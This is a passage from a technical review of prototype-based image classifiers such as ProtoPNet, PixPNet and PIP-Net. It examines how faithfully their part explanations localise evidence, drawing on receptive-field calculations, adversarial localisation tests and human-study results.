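The deletion test depends on how a network reacts to black pixels. Sacha, Jura and colleagues tested the boxes more directly in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). If a box contained everything that produced a score, changing the rest of the photograph would not affect the score.

For each CUB test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10 per cent of its upsampled map, twice the share that Chen and colleagues used. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, with an adversarial attack: over 40 small steps, the attack used the gradient to find the changes that lowered the score most. They measured four effects:

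- Location change is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that the two do not have in common.
- Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's highest score falls.
- Rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that score higher than this one.
- Accuracy change is the difference in classification accuracy before and after the attack.

All four would be zero for perfectly aligned boxes. The team also proposed a two-part remedy. First, each training image goes through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and an extra training term penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. Second, half of the training images have one to six random rectangles covered with grey or noise. The table shows each network with a ResNet-34 encoder, first in its standard form and then in the best variant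 with the remedy.

| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 → 68.2 |
| with remedy | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 → 75.8 |
| with remedy | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 → 76.0 |
| with remedy | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 → 77.4 |
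| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 → 70.4 |
| with remedy | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 → 78.0 |

ProtoPNet's highest score fell by almost a quarter, although nothing inside the box changed. TesNet's fell much less. Sacha and colleagues attribute this to TesNet's similarity measure, because removing the special terms from its training objective made little difference. If so, the activation figures are also hard to compare between networks. ProtoTree's score fell by only 6.5 per cent, but its accuracy dropped by 12.1 points, more than ProtoPNet's.

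The remedy did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs, but it barely helped ProtoPool. Covering random rectangles was often enough alone. On CUB, it lowered ProtoPNet's activation change to 5.0 per cent and raised its accuracy to 78.6 per cent. TesNet's best variant used only the rectangles. On Stanford Cars, however, the rectangles had almost no effect on ProtoPNet, whose activation change stayed at about 28 per cent until the team added the extra training term. That term lengthens training by about 40 per cent.

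An adversarial attack searches for the most damaging change, so the results show that pixels outside the box can alter a score, but not how much they contributed to it in the original photograph. A good result after the remedy also doesn't prove that the box contains every pixel that affects the score, because the encoder's receptive field is as large as before and a stronger attack might still succeed.

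### Transformers make the problem worse

Self-attention mixes information between patches, so the position of a latent patch in a vision transformer is an even less reliable indication of what the patch represents. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two photographs for which a ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder produced heat maps scattered mostly over the background. We cannot tell from the maps alone whether the network relied on the background, because a latent patch located there may carry information about the bird.

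Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this mixing by encoding each explained region without the other image patches. On CUB, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for ProtoPNet, 48 for ProtoPFormer and 82 for ProtoViT, which left ProtoViT close to chance. Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar input, since these networks had never seen isolated regions during training, but retraining the last layers on isolated regions recovered only part of the accuracy.

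They also did the reverse, painting over the explained part with the image's mean colour while leaving the rest visible. In existing networks, the evidence credited to the part stayed at 75 to 95 per cent of its original value. The measure would also be high for any score that never gets near zero, whatever the region contains, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. But together with the loss of accuracy when only the explained part was visible, they suggest that much of the evidence credited to a part came from elsewhere in the picture.

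### What a better map leaves open

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* adopted PRP for its pictures, partly because of the results of Xu-Darme and colleagues. That is a sensible choice for convolutional networks, and on a laptop graphics processor one PRP map took only about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies. However, PRP is post hoc, and another method can produce a different picture of the same match. For ProtoTree's test patches, SmoothGrad missed the bird 14.5 per cent of the time and PRP 0.5 per cent, although the network and its scores were identical. PRP also did better on the deletion test in this case, but SmoothGrad did better on it for the ProtoPNet with VGG-19.

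Even a perfect map would only show which pixels mattered. If it marked a woodpecker's red belly, the score could have come from the colour, the texture of the feathers or the curve of the outline, and the map would look much the same in each case. Xu-Darme and colleagues argue that some matches are unintelligible even when the network is clearly using the bird, because two patches can be close in latent space without looking alike. They conclude that classifying by distance in latent space is not enough to make a network interpretable.

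## Can a network be built so that each prototype covers a known patch?

Saliency methods such as PRP estimate, after the fact, which pixels produced a similarity score. An alternative is to build an encoder with small receptive fields, so that each latent patch depends on only a small part of the photograph, then calculate where that part lies and display exactly that part.

### How a receptive field grows

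VGG-13 is a convenient example because it is a plain stack of layers. It has five blocks, each with two layers of 3 × 3 filters and then a pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in every 2 × 2 square and so halves the width and height of the grid. Let r be the width of a field in pixels, and j the distance in pixels between the fields of neighbouring grid positions. Both start at 1. A layer whose filters are k positions wide and move s positions at a time changes them as follows:

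r ← r + (k − 1) · j, and then j ← s · j.

A layer of 3 × 3 filters therefore adds 2j to the width, while a pooling layer adds j and then doubles j.

| Block | Width after each filter layer | Width after pooling | Distance between fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10, 14 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 24, 32 | 36 | 8 |
| 4 | 52, 68 | 76 | 16 |
| 5 | 108, 140 | 156 | 32 |

The receptive field grows mostly in the late layers, where one step spans many pixels. The fourth block alone adds 40 pixels to its width, more than the first three blocks together. In a network cut after the fourth pooling layer, each latent patch depends on at most 76 × 76 pixels, or 11.5 per cent of a 224 × 224 photograph. After the fifth pooling layer, the field is 156 pixels wide and can cover almost half of the photograph.

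*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* gives a mean receptive field of 9.69 per cent of the photograph for VGG-13 cut after the fourth pooling layer. A full field is 76 pixels wide and covers 11.5 per cent, but fields near the border extend beyond the photograph and are clipped. Of the 14 positions along each side of the grid, the two outermost have fields 46 pixels wide after clipping, the next two 62, and the ten in the middle 76. The average width is 69.7 pixels, and a square of that width covers 9.69 per cent of the photograph.

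Upsampling treats each position in this grid as a 16 × 16 pixel square, but the pixels that can affect a position's score, its receptive field, cover up to 22 times that area. The receptive fields of two neighbouring positions share 79 per cent of their pixels.

The formula is enough for a plain stack, but many encoders have branches that split and rejoin. The algorithm in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* computes the exact field of every value in such a network. It starts with the input, where each pixel's field is the pixel itself, and goes through the layers in the order of computation. Each output value receives the fields of all the values it depends on, and the algorithm merges overlapping boxes where it can. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) also displays each prototype as its receptive field,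 which it finds with a brute-force "ping" method.

### PixPNet

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* introduces PixPNet, which keeps ProtoPNet's prototypes and projection. PixPNet displays a projected prototype as the receptive field of the latent patch it came from, and it displays the matching region in a new photograph the same way. Both pictures therefore contain every pixel that could have influenced the comparison.

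To make a heat map, they start with zeros and write each similarity score into all the pixels of its field. Where fields overlap, the pixel keeps the highest score, because the network uses only a prototype's highest score. They also weight each score so that it is strongest at the centre of its field. This reflects earlier findings that central pixels usually matter more, but they assume this holds for the encoder being explained rather than measuring it. The weighting is mild, and in the middle of a field's edge it is still 88 per cent of its value at the centre.

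To find encoders with small receptive fields, the designers cut 21 pretrained networks at various layers, added a new classification layer to each, and trained them briefly on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. They then looked for encoders that no other encoder beat on both field size and accuracy. The best encoders on ImageNette were mostly also the best on CUB and Stanford Cars.

PixPNet also makes changes unrelated to receptive fields. It uses cosine distance, which Willard and colleagues found to account for most of the accuracy gains in this family of models. If two prototypes would project to the same latent patch, one takes the next nearest patch instead. The published settings give ProtoPNet's cluster and separation costs a weight of zero, so cross-entropy alone shapes the latent space between projections.

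### What a smaller field costs

The table shows results for PixPNet on uncropped CUB photographs. The last three columns give the percentage of a photograph's pixels that the relevance ordering test had to restore to return a prototype's score to its original value, so lower is better.

| Encoder, and where it ends | Mean field (%) | Accuracy (%) | PixPNet's map | Upsampling | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
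| VGG-13, fourth pooling | 9.69 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 | – |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling | 15.7 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 35.5 | – |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling | 33.5 | 78.1 | 29.5 | 99.2 | – |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 | – |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 | – |
| ResNeXt, third stage | 100 | 81.8 | – | – | – |
| ResNet-18, second stage | 15.4 | 57.2 | 4.1 | 96.8 | 25.4 |
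| ResNet-50, third stage | 69.8 | 76.6 | 72.8 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

The network with the smallest field in the table is 6.5 points less accurate than the one with the largest, but they also differ in other ways. Ending VGG-13 or VGG-16 one block earlier lowers accuracy by about three points and reduces the mean field to less than a third of its size. The choice of encoder can affect accuracy far more, as VGG-16 and ResNet-18 have almost the same mean field when cut early but differ in accuracy by 19 points. The PixPNet with the smallest field in the table is 75.3 per cent accurate, about the same as the best single ProtoPNet that Chen and colleagues trained on full photographs (75.7 per cent), though cosine distance probably helps PixPNet.

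A small receptive field reduces accuracy more on Stanford Cars than on CUB. When VGG-16 ends at the fourth pooling layer instead of the fifth, its accuracy on Cars drops from 84.9 to 80.1 per cent, a loss of 4.9 points compared with 3.4 on CUB.

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* counts every PixPNet in its comparison as one that localises to object parts. The most accurate one does not, because its mean field is 100 per cent and every prototype's picture is therefore the entire photograph. Another network's mean of 52.5 per cent is misleading, because by the formula above the field at the centre of its grid is 212 × 212 pixels, or 90 per cent of the photograph. Only the networks that end at the fourth pooling layer have pictures roughly the size of a bird's part, and the most accurate of these in the full set of results, a VGG-19, reached 77.1 per cent.

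PixPNet's map did best in the relevance ordering test with all ten encoders that have results. It has an advantage over upsampling because it marks out the field by construction, and restoring the whole field of the best match always restores that match's score. With VGG-13, however, it needed 13.0 per cent of the pixels, slightly more than the 11.5 per cent in the largest field. The excess is probably due to the centre weighting, which can rank the middle of a neighbouring field above the corners of the best one. The comparison with PRP covers only two encoders, one of them a poor classifier, because PRP's code supports only ResNets.

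### What the guarantee covers

Each latent patch's vector and similarity scores depend only on the pixels in its receptive field, so replacing everything outside that field with noise would leave them exactly the same. Sacha and colleagues' attack, which alters only the pixels outside a box, could not lower a match's score if that box were the match's receptive field. At most, it could create a better match elsewhere in the photograph.

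The method cannot show which pixels inside the field mattered. A field of 76 × 76 pixels contains 17,328 colour values, which PixPNet's encoder condenses into 192 numbers. If the field surrounds a beak, it probably also contains part of the face and some sky or foliage, and any of these could have produced the match. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* argues that nobody can verify an attribution to individual pixels within a field. A user could still apply PRP or SmoothGrad inside the field, which would confine any error to a known area, but the resulting map would again be an estimate.

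Unlike upsampling, this approach produces a picture that includes everything the score depended on. The picture may also include a lot that did not affect the score. This matters less when the receptive field is small, so a network with a large field gains little from the same guarantee.

### Ten numbers instead of 4,000

PixPNet also simplifies the last step of classification. A species' score is the unweighted sum of its ten prototypes' similarity scores, so a complete account of the score involves ten numbers. ProtoPNet's involves 4,000, or 20 if only the evidence in the species' favour is counted.

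The plain sum removes the need for ProtoPNet's third training stage, which refits the last layer, and so avoids a side effect of that stage. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, found that the refitting makes some of the weights between prototypes and their own species negative. A close match with such a prototype then lowers its species' score instead of raising it.

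The ten prototype scores for a species explain how high it scored, but not why it won. A reader must also know that the other 199 species scored lower, and their totals depend on another 1,990 prototypes. The ten scores are therefore not a sufficient explanation in the sense that Soria and colleagues use, because they place no limit on what the other species might score.

*Tell me why* (2025) proposes a more modest measure, the fraction of the total prediction that the displayed prototypes account for, and suggests printing it on the score sheet. The three printed prototypes of the red-bellied woodpecker account for 52 per cent, and a PixPNet explanation that lists all ten prototypes always accounts for 100 per cent.

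### Do prototypes stay on the same part?

A known field does not ensure that a prototype matches the same part of the bird each time. Huang and colleagues proposed two scores to measure this, based on the 15 body parts that annotators marked as points in CUB. For each prototype and each test photograph of its species, they place a 72 × 72 pixel box around the peak of the upsampled similarity map and record which parts fall inside.

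Let aᵢⱼ be the share of photographs in which part i lies inside the box of prototype j. A prototype is consistent if at least one part is inside its box in 80 per cent of the photographs or more. The consistency score is the share of all M prototypes that are consistent:

S_con = (number of prototypes j with maxᵢ aᵢⱼ ≥ 0.8) / M.

For the stability score, they add random noise to each photograph and place the box again. The score is the share of photographs in which the box still contains exactly the same parts, averaged over the prototypes.

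ProtoPNet's consistency score was between 15.1 and 31.6 per cent, depending on the encoder, so most of its prototypes did not consistently match the same part across images. TesNet's score was between 46.8 and 63.1 per cent. Networks with higher scores also tended to be more accurate. Huang and colleagues expected this, since a network that compares a head with a stomach should make more mistakes.

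The main weakness of both scores is that they use a fixed box, which covers 10.3 per cent of the photograph whatever the encoder's receptive field. That is close to the true field of a VGG-13 cut after the fourth pooling layer, but only a tenth of the pixels that can influence a prototype in most other networks. A high score shows that the peak of the map stays near one part, but does not show whether the network used that part. Huang and colleagues' own network had the highest consistency in the comparison, 72.0 per cent, with a DenseNet-161, whose field is the entire photograph. They added a training term that makes the similarities between grid positions resemble those in an earlier layer, where fields are still small. This helps keep information in place but does not limit how far away it can come from.

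The 80 per cent threshold also matters, because many prototypes fell just below it. When PixPNet's designers calculated average frequencies instead, most were between 60 and 80 per cent.

PixPNet with VGG-13 reached a consistency of 66.9 per cent, but this isn't directly comparable with ProtoPNet's figures. PixPNet's evaluation counted the left and right versions of a part as one and ignored parts that were not visible, and both changes can only raise the score. The photographs were also uncropped, so the birds were smaller and more parts fitted into the box. Comparing two ways of placing the box for the same network is fairer. With VGG-13, centring the box by receptive field gave 66.9 per cent, while centring it by upsampling gave 48.1. With ResNet-50, upsampling did better, at 53.5 against 47.9.

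Stability was lower with most of the smaller fields. It was 64.2 per cent for the VGG-19 with a mean field of 70.4 per cent, and 45.0 per cent for the VGG-13 with a mean field of 9.69 per cent. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* calls the decrease marginal, which seems too generous, especially as every ProtoPNet that Huang and colleagues tested scored above 53 per cent.

*Tell me why* adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird images with more precise part annotations. This precision makes it easier to identify which part a prototype is on, but it doesn't show which pixels influenced the score.

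### Proto-BagNets and retinal scans

A small field is easiest to justify when the evidence is small. In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) looked for drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. They replaced ProtoPNet's encoder with a BagNet, a convolutional network designed to have small fields. Each latent patch depends on 33 × 33 pixels, or 0.44 per cent of a 496 × 496 scan, which is large enough to hold a druse. Their ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 encoder had a field of 427 × 427 pixels, and its prototypes covered almost the entire retina.

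Proto-BagNet has five prototypes for healthy scans and five for diseased ones. Because drusen can appear in several places, the network averages each prototype's five highest scores instead of using only the highest. An ophthalmologist who saw the five disease prototypes without context could describe each one, for example as "soft drusen". All five came from regions with drusen. In 40 annotated test scans, 84 per cent of the regions that best matched these prototypes contained drusen.

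The team then blacked out everything except the regions that matched the ten prototypes best, which together cover at most 22 per cent of a scan. The network separated healthy from diseased scans just as well as before. This confirms that the design works as intended, though the result was largely predictable, since those regions contained every pixel that affected the scores the network had used. When the team also blacked out the regions that matched a disease prototype, the predicted probability of drusen in diseased scans fell by 0.42 on average.

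On the 498 test scans, Proto-BagNet was 96.8 per cent accurate and ProtoPNet 99.8 per cent, or 16 errors against one. Djoumessi and colleagues call Proto-BagNet's accuracy comparable to that of other networks, but judging by the published detection rates, 15 of its errors were missed drusen. An ordinary BagNet without prototypes made about six errors, so the small receptive field explains only part of the drop in accuracy. The team acknowledges that some of its other choices, including the averaging and the extra training terms, trade off against accuracy.

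### Cropping before encoding

One can also limit what a prototype depends on without changing the encoder. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) first divides a photograph into segments with SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. It then cuts out the rectangle around each segment, enlarges it, and passes it through a ResNet-50 separately. Each of the 11 crops from a CUB photograph yields one vector, and the network compares its prototypes with these vectors. Once the crops are fixed, pixels outside a crop cannot affect its scores, however large the encoder's receptive field is. However, the crop boundaries still depend on the whole photograph, because SAM2 uses all of it to find the segments.

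ProtoMask identified 73.0 per cent of the birds in uncropped photographs, compared with 63.5 for a ProtoPNet and 71.8 for a PIP-Net trained under similar conditions. None of the three networks was fully tuned. ProtoMask's accuracy fell to 60.1 per cent with SLIT, a segmentation method that predicts outlines, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the segments.

The segments also vary from one photograph to the next. Meinert and colleagues found that SAM2 produced masks with the same meaning within a class only 9 per cent of the time on average. If a wing is a separate segment in one photograph and merges with the body in another, a wing prototype may have nothing suitable to match. SAM2's segments can also overlap and differ greatly in size, so some prototypes may represent a whole bird. The team still uses PRP to show which pixels mattered inside a crop.

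### Why transformers resist the method

In a convolutional network, a designer can keep the receptive field small by taking features from an early layer. A standard vision transformer has no such layer, because self-attention mixes the patches from the start. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* lists a mean receptive field of 100 per cent for ProtoPFormer. Encoding crops separately, as ProtoMask does, would limit the field to each crop, but the transformer would lose the context it normally uses. Tomczyk and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply with isolated regions, which suggests that losing this context can do serious harm.

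*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) describes a design that keeps the transformer and makes the explained region more flexible. Each prototype is a set of vectors, which the network matches with a set of image patches that together can form any shape, such as a gazelle's horns. These matches are the explanation, which the paper calls faithful because it needs no post hoc computation. The explanation is faithful to the matching step, but the encoder is a frozen vision transformer, so the vector at a horn can already contain information from the rest of the animal or the background. The highlighted patches therefore may not include every pixel that influenced the match.

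## Do images that are close in latent space look alike to people?

Even if a prototype's picture contains every pixel that contributed to a match, the two matching patches may not look alike. For example, PixPNet could correctly show that a prototype of a woodpecker's head matched a patch of bark, but a reader would still not know what the two have in common.

The training objective does little to make a network's measure of similarity match people's. *PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, illustrates this with clip-art scenes in two classes. Every scene in one class contains a sun or a dog, and no scene in the other contains either. A person would probably use one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. But ProtoPNet's cluster cost only pulls some patch of each scene towards some prototype of its class. The network could therefore map suns and dogs to the same region of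 latent space and classify every scene correctly with a single prototype. It might then explain a picture of a dog by showing a picture of the sun, even if the boxes marking the dog and the sun were both placed correctly.

### Faint noise and compressed photographs

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if patches with a high similarity score look alike to people and patches that look alike to people get a high score. They tested both conditions on CUB, using ProtoPNets with three encoders.

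To test whether a high score implies a visible likeness, the researchers took correctly classified photographs in which a prototype matched a sensible place and searched for faint noise that would move the match elsewhere. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph. After they added the noise, the prototype matched the bird's stomach with an even higher score, although the photograph looked the same and the network still identified the species correctly.

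The team repeated this on 200 photographs, trying the five highest-scoring prototypes for each. They moved at least one of the five matches in 99.5 per cent of the photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and in 93.0 per cent with a ResNet-34. This criterion is lenient, because moving one match in five is enough and the new location may be close to the old one. The figures show that matches are easy to move, but they don't measure how often matches end up on a different body part. Part of the effect may also come from poor localisation, since the latent patch at the stomach can depend on pixels from the head.

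Adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images, reduced the success rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent. It also reduced accuracy on clean photographs from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent with the ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent with the ResNet-34.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether images that look alike to people are close in latent space. They used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail and leaves faint blocks and smears. They compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species to 20 per cent quality and left those of the other 100 unchanged, as could happen when a dataset combines two sources. They then tested the trained networks on the same test photographs with and without compression. In the examples they show from the compressed species, the top prototype's score dropped sharply without the compression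 artefacts, and other prototypes ranked highest instead.

The accuracy figures show how heavily the networks relied on the artefacts. In the table's "matching" test set, images of the same 100 species are compressed as in the training set, while the "clean" test set has no added compression.

| Encoder | Matching test set | Clean test set | Clean test set, after random compression in training | Ordinary ProtoPNet |
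|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 76.3 | 76.4 |

The matching and clean test sets differ only in their photographs of the 100 compressed species. Assuming both halves of the matching set were equally easy, accuracy on those species fell from about 80 per cent on the matching set to between 9 and 18 per cent on the clean set. The artefacts probably also explain why these networks did better on the matching set than an ordinary ProtoPNet does on normal photographs, since the networks can use them to narrow the choice to half of the species. A viewer would learn none of this from the explanation, because the prototype's picture shows a wing or a head and the viewer naturally assumes that this part produced the match.

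The fourth column shows the effect of a simple remedy, randomly compressing training photographs of all species with a probability of one half. The scores then changed less erratically, though the problem did not disappear. Random compression left accuracy on clean photographs within two points of an ordinary ProtoPNet's, so Hoffmann and colleagues' statement that their countermeasures reduce accuracy applies mainly to adversarial training.

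Neither experiment tested human participants, so the claim that people see almost no difference is the team's judgement. That claim is easy to accept for the noise. At 20 per cent JPEG quality, a careful viewer might notice some damage, but hardly enough to mistake one species for another.

### What people make of the matches

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hired 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that explain a prediction with a heat map: GradCAM, a post hoc method for ordinary networks, and BagNet, the network with small receptive fields on which Proto-BagNet builds. The studies hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

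In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The distinction results below are for birds that the network classified correctly.

| Result on CUB (%) | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | GradCAM | BagNet |
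|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 73.2 | 66.0 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 53.6 | 62.8 | 67.2 | 57.6 |
| Correct class chosen out of four | 54.5 | 33.8 | 71.2 | 45.6 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions under every method. With ProtoTree, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. In the distinction task, prototypes helped participants less than GradCAM's heat maps did, but the displays were so different that this result may partly reflect how easy each was to read.

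ProtoTree's result on the distinction task bears most directly on visual similarity. The full tree overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so Kim and colleagues showed participants the network's own decisions up to the last two forks. At those forks, participants decided for themselves whether each prototype was present in the photograph. They reached the correct class 33.8 per cent of the time. If the two decisions were independent and equally hard, participants agreed with the network on about 58 per cent of them, not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Confusion about decision trees is an unlikely cause, because participants scored 86.5 per cent on questions about a simple example tree.

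Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it had matched. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable between images, so the team used a rank correlation instead. It was −0.25 in the distinction study and −0.52 in the agreement study, and neither was statistically significant. A negative value seems to mean agreement here, presumably because rank 1 is the best match.

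Kim and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet's measure of similarity also differs from people's. But the published p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what one would get from only ten pairs of numbers, perhaps one for each of a species' ten prototypes. With ten pairs, even a correlation of −0.6 would not be significant, so the ProtoPNet result is compatible with no agreement or a moderate amount. The evidence for a difference is much stronger for ProtoTree.

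People still liked having explanations. Before switching to a network without them, participants wanted it to be 6.2 per cent more accurate for low-risk uses such as naming birds, and 10.9 per cent more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. Their willingness to give up accuracy is a concern because the same explanations also made wrong predictions convincing.

### Clear prototypes, poor matches

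*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) criticises HIVE for using a fine rating scale, which is unreliable when people disagree about what each step means. It also objects that ProtoPNet's rectangles can include parts of the bird that the heat map does not highlight, and that HIVE hid the similarity scores the network uses.

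In their own study, also on Mechanical Turk, participants mostly had to choose between two options. The images had an outline around the region where the heat map exceeded 70 per cent, instead of a rectangle. The study covered six prototype networks and ACE, a method that finds recurring image segments without class labels. One of the networks, SPARROW, is a version of ProtoPNet with extra training terms that keep prototypes distinct and close to the training images. The photographs came from CUB, Stanford Cars and a set of seven classes of cats, dogs and their relatives.

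The study had three parts. First, participants judged whether a prototype marked a relevant and identifying part of the animal or car. Second, they judged whether a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph showed the same thing. In the first two parts, they compared two methods at a time and could answer "both" or "none". Third, they looked at a photograph's ten highest-scoring prototypes and guessed which class the network had chosen.

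| Method | Prototype accepted (%) | Prototype and match judged similar (%) | Network's choice guessed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | – |

People accepted most of the prototypes but fewer than half of the matches. The contrast was clearest for ProtoTree, where they accepted 89.6 per cent of the prototypes and only 35.0 per cent of the matches. The match figures depend somewhat on the format, because a participant who always picked the better of two good matches would accept only 50 per cent. But the actual average across methods was about 36 per cent, so people must have answered "none" considerably more often than "both".

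When participants had to choose one of the two matches, they chose TesNet's match 71.9 per cent of the time and ProtoPNet's 64.5 per cent. All the other methods did worse than ProtoPNet, so most of the later networks in this comparison did not improve on the original in this respect, even if they gained in accuracy or brevity.

Some of the poor matches may have been outlined inaccurately, because the outlines came from heat maps. But more accurate maps would not always help. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues applied PRP to a ProtoPNet's prototype of a red-breasted merganser, a diving duck. The prototype's box showed the back of the head, whereas PRP highlighted the beak, and they found the result no easier to interpret.

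Davoodi and colleagues also describe a case where the objective itself seems to be responsible. TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy on the cats and dogs with only seven prototypes, one per class, but the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. A network classifies a photograph correctly as long as the photograph is closer to the right prototype than to the others, even if the right prototype is quite far away. A single prototype also has to represent every wolf or fox in the dataset. Using fewer prototypes makes an explanation shorter but can therefore make each comparison less convincing.

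The high scores for guessing the network's choice are weak evidence about the pictures, because each prototype came with a class number and a relative score, and participants could often have found the answer by counting the class numbers. ProtoPool's prototypes came with three class numbers each, which makes counting much harder, and participants guessed correctly only 48.8 per cent of the time. The test also left out every photograph for which the ten prototypes alone did not reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool on CUB, ten prototypes reproduced only 12 per cent of the decisions, and even 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced just 39 per cent.

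A smaller study by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues had 15 participants and used ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles and toasters. When participants saw the prototypes for a class, they named it correctly 98 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 55 per cent with ProtoTree. But all of them found a prototype useful in only 27 per cent of cases for ProtoPNet and 20 per cent for ProtoTree. ProtoTree's low figure does not contradict the 89.6 per cent that Davoodi and colleagues found, because the questions were different. A prototype on a path through the tree may clearly show part of an aeroplane and still be useless for recognising a snowmobile.

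### Telling the viewer which feature matters

One response is to leave the network as it is and add a written explanation of each match. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, alter a photograph in five ways and measure how much each alteration lowers a prototype's score. They shift the hue, reduce the saturation or the contrast, smooth away fine texture, or distort shapes by displacing the pixels along a wave. If g is the original score and ĝ the score at the same position after an alteration, the local importance of the altered feature is

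φ = g − ĝ.

A global score for the prototype averages φ over all training photographs, weighted by g. Most photographs do not contain the part in question, so altering them changes their scores very little, and an unweighted average would make every feature seem unimportant.

The method corrected some misreadings of a ProtoPNet trained on CUB. One prototype appeared to show webbed feet, but its score depended mainly on hue, and its best matches in other species were red feet. Another appeared to show a red eye, but it also matched birds with dark eyes because it responded to the light and dark stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked alike to people, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, another on texture, and the other two on hue.

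Comparing features requires alterations of similar strength, so the team adjusted the alterations until each moved the training photographs by the same average distance in latent space. This rule is reasonable, but a different one could change which feature appears most important. The alterations also overlap, since smoothing texture can soften an outline.

Nauta and colleagues evaluated their method entirely computationally. They argue, correctly, that users can't say which features the network relies on, but users could have shown whether the added text helped them predict a score. Instead, the team compared the global scores from training and test photographs and reported no significant difference. However, their p-values are extremely small, which would normally indicate a difference in the test they used. The examples are therefore better evidence for the method than this comparison.

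### Two views of the same patch

PIP-Net changes the training so that similarity in latent space should correspond better to what people see. Nauta and colleagues make two altered copies of every training image, using changes that a person would consider minor. At each grid position, the encoder produces a list of probabilities, one per prototype, that add up to 1. If z′ and z″ are the lists for the same patch in the two copies, the alignment loss is

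L = − average over positions of log(z′ · z″).

The loss is zero when both copies assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. It is 0.69 when both split the patch equally between the same two prototypes, and very large when they assign it to different ones. The loss would also be zero if the network assigned every patch of every image to one prototype, so a second term penalizes leaving any prototype unused in a batch. PIP-Net first trains with only these two terms, without class labels, and then adds the classification loss.

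The alignment loss trains the network to assign two slightly different views of a wing to the same prototype. This should help with changes like those in the compression experiment if the training includes them, but it does not directly prevent a wing and a tail from sharing a prototype.

To check the result, the team measured purity on CUB. For each prototype, they took the ten highest-scoring patches and calculated how often these contained the same annotated body part. Average purity on test photographs was 46 per cent for ProtoPNet and 14 per cent for ProtoTree. PIP-Net reached 65 per cent with a ResNet encoder and 93 per cent with ConvNeXt. Changing the encoder therefore made a larger difference than moving from ProtoPNet to PIP-Net with a ResNet. After the first training stage alone, purity was only 29 per cent with the ResNet and 60 per cent with ConvNeXt, so the class labels also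 raised purity a lot.

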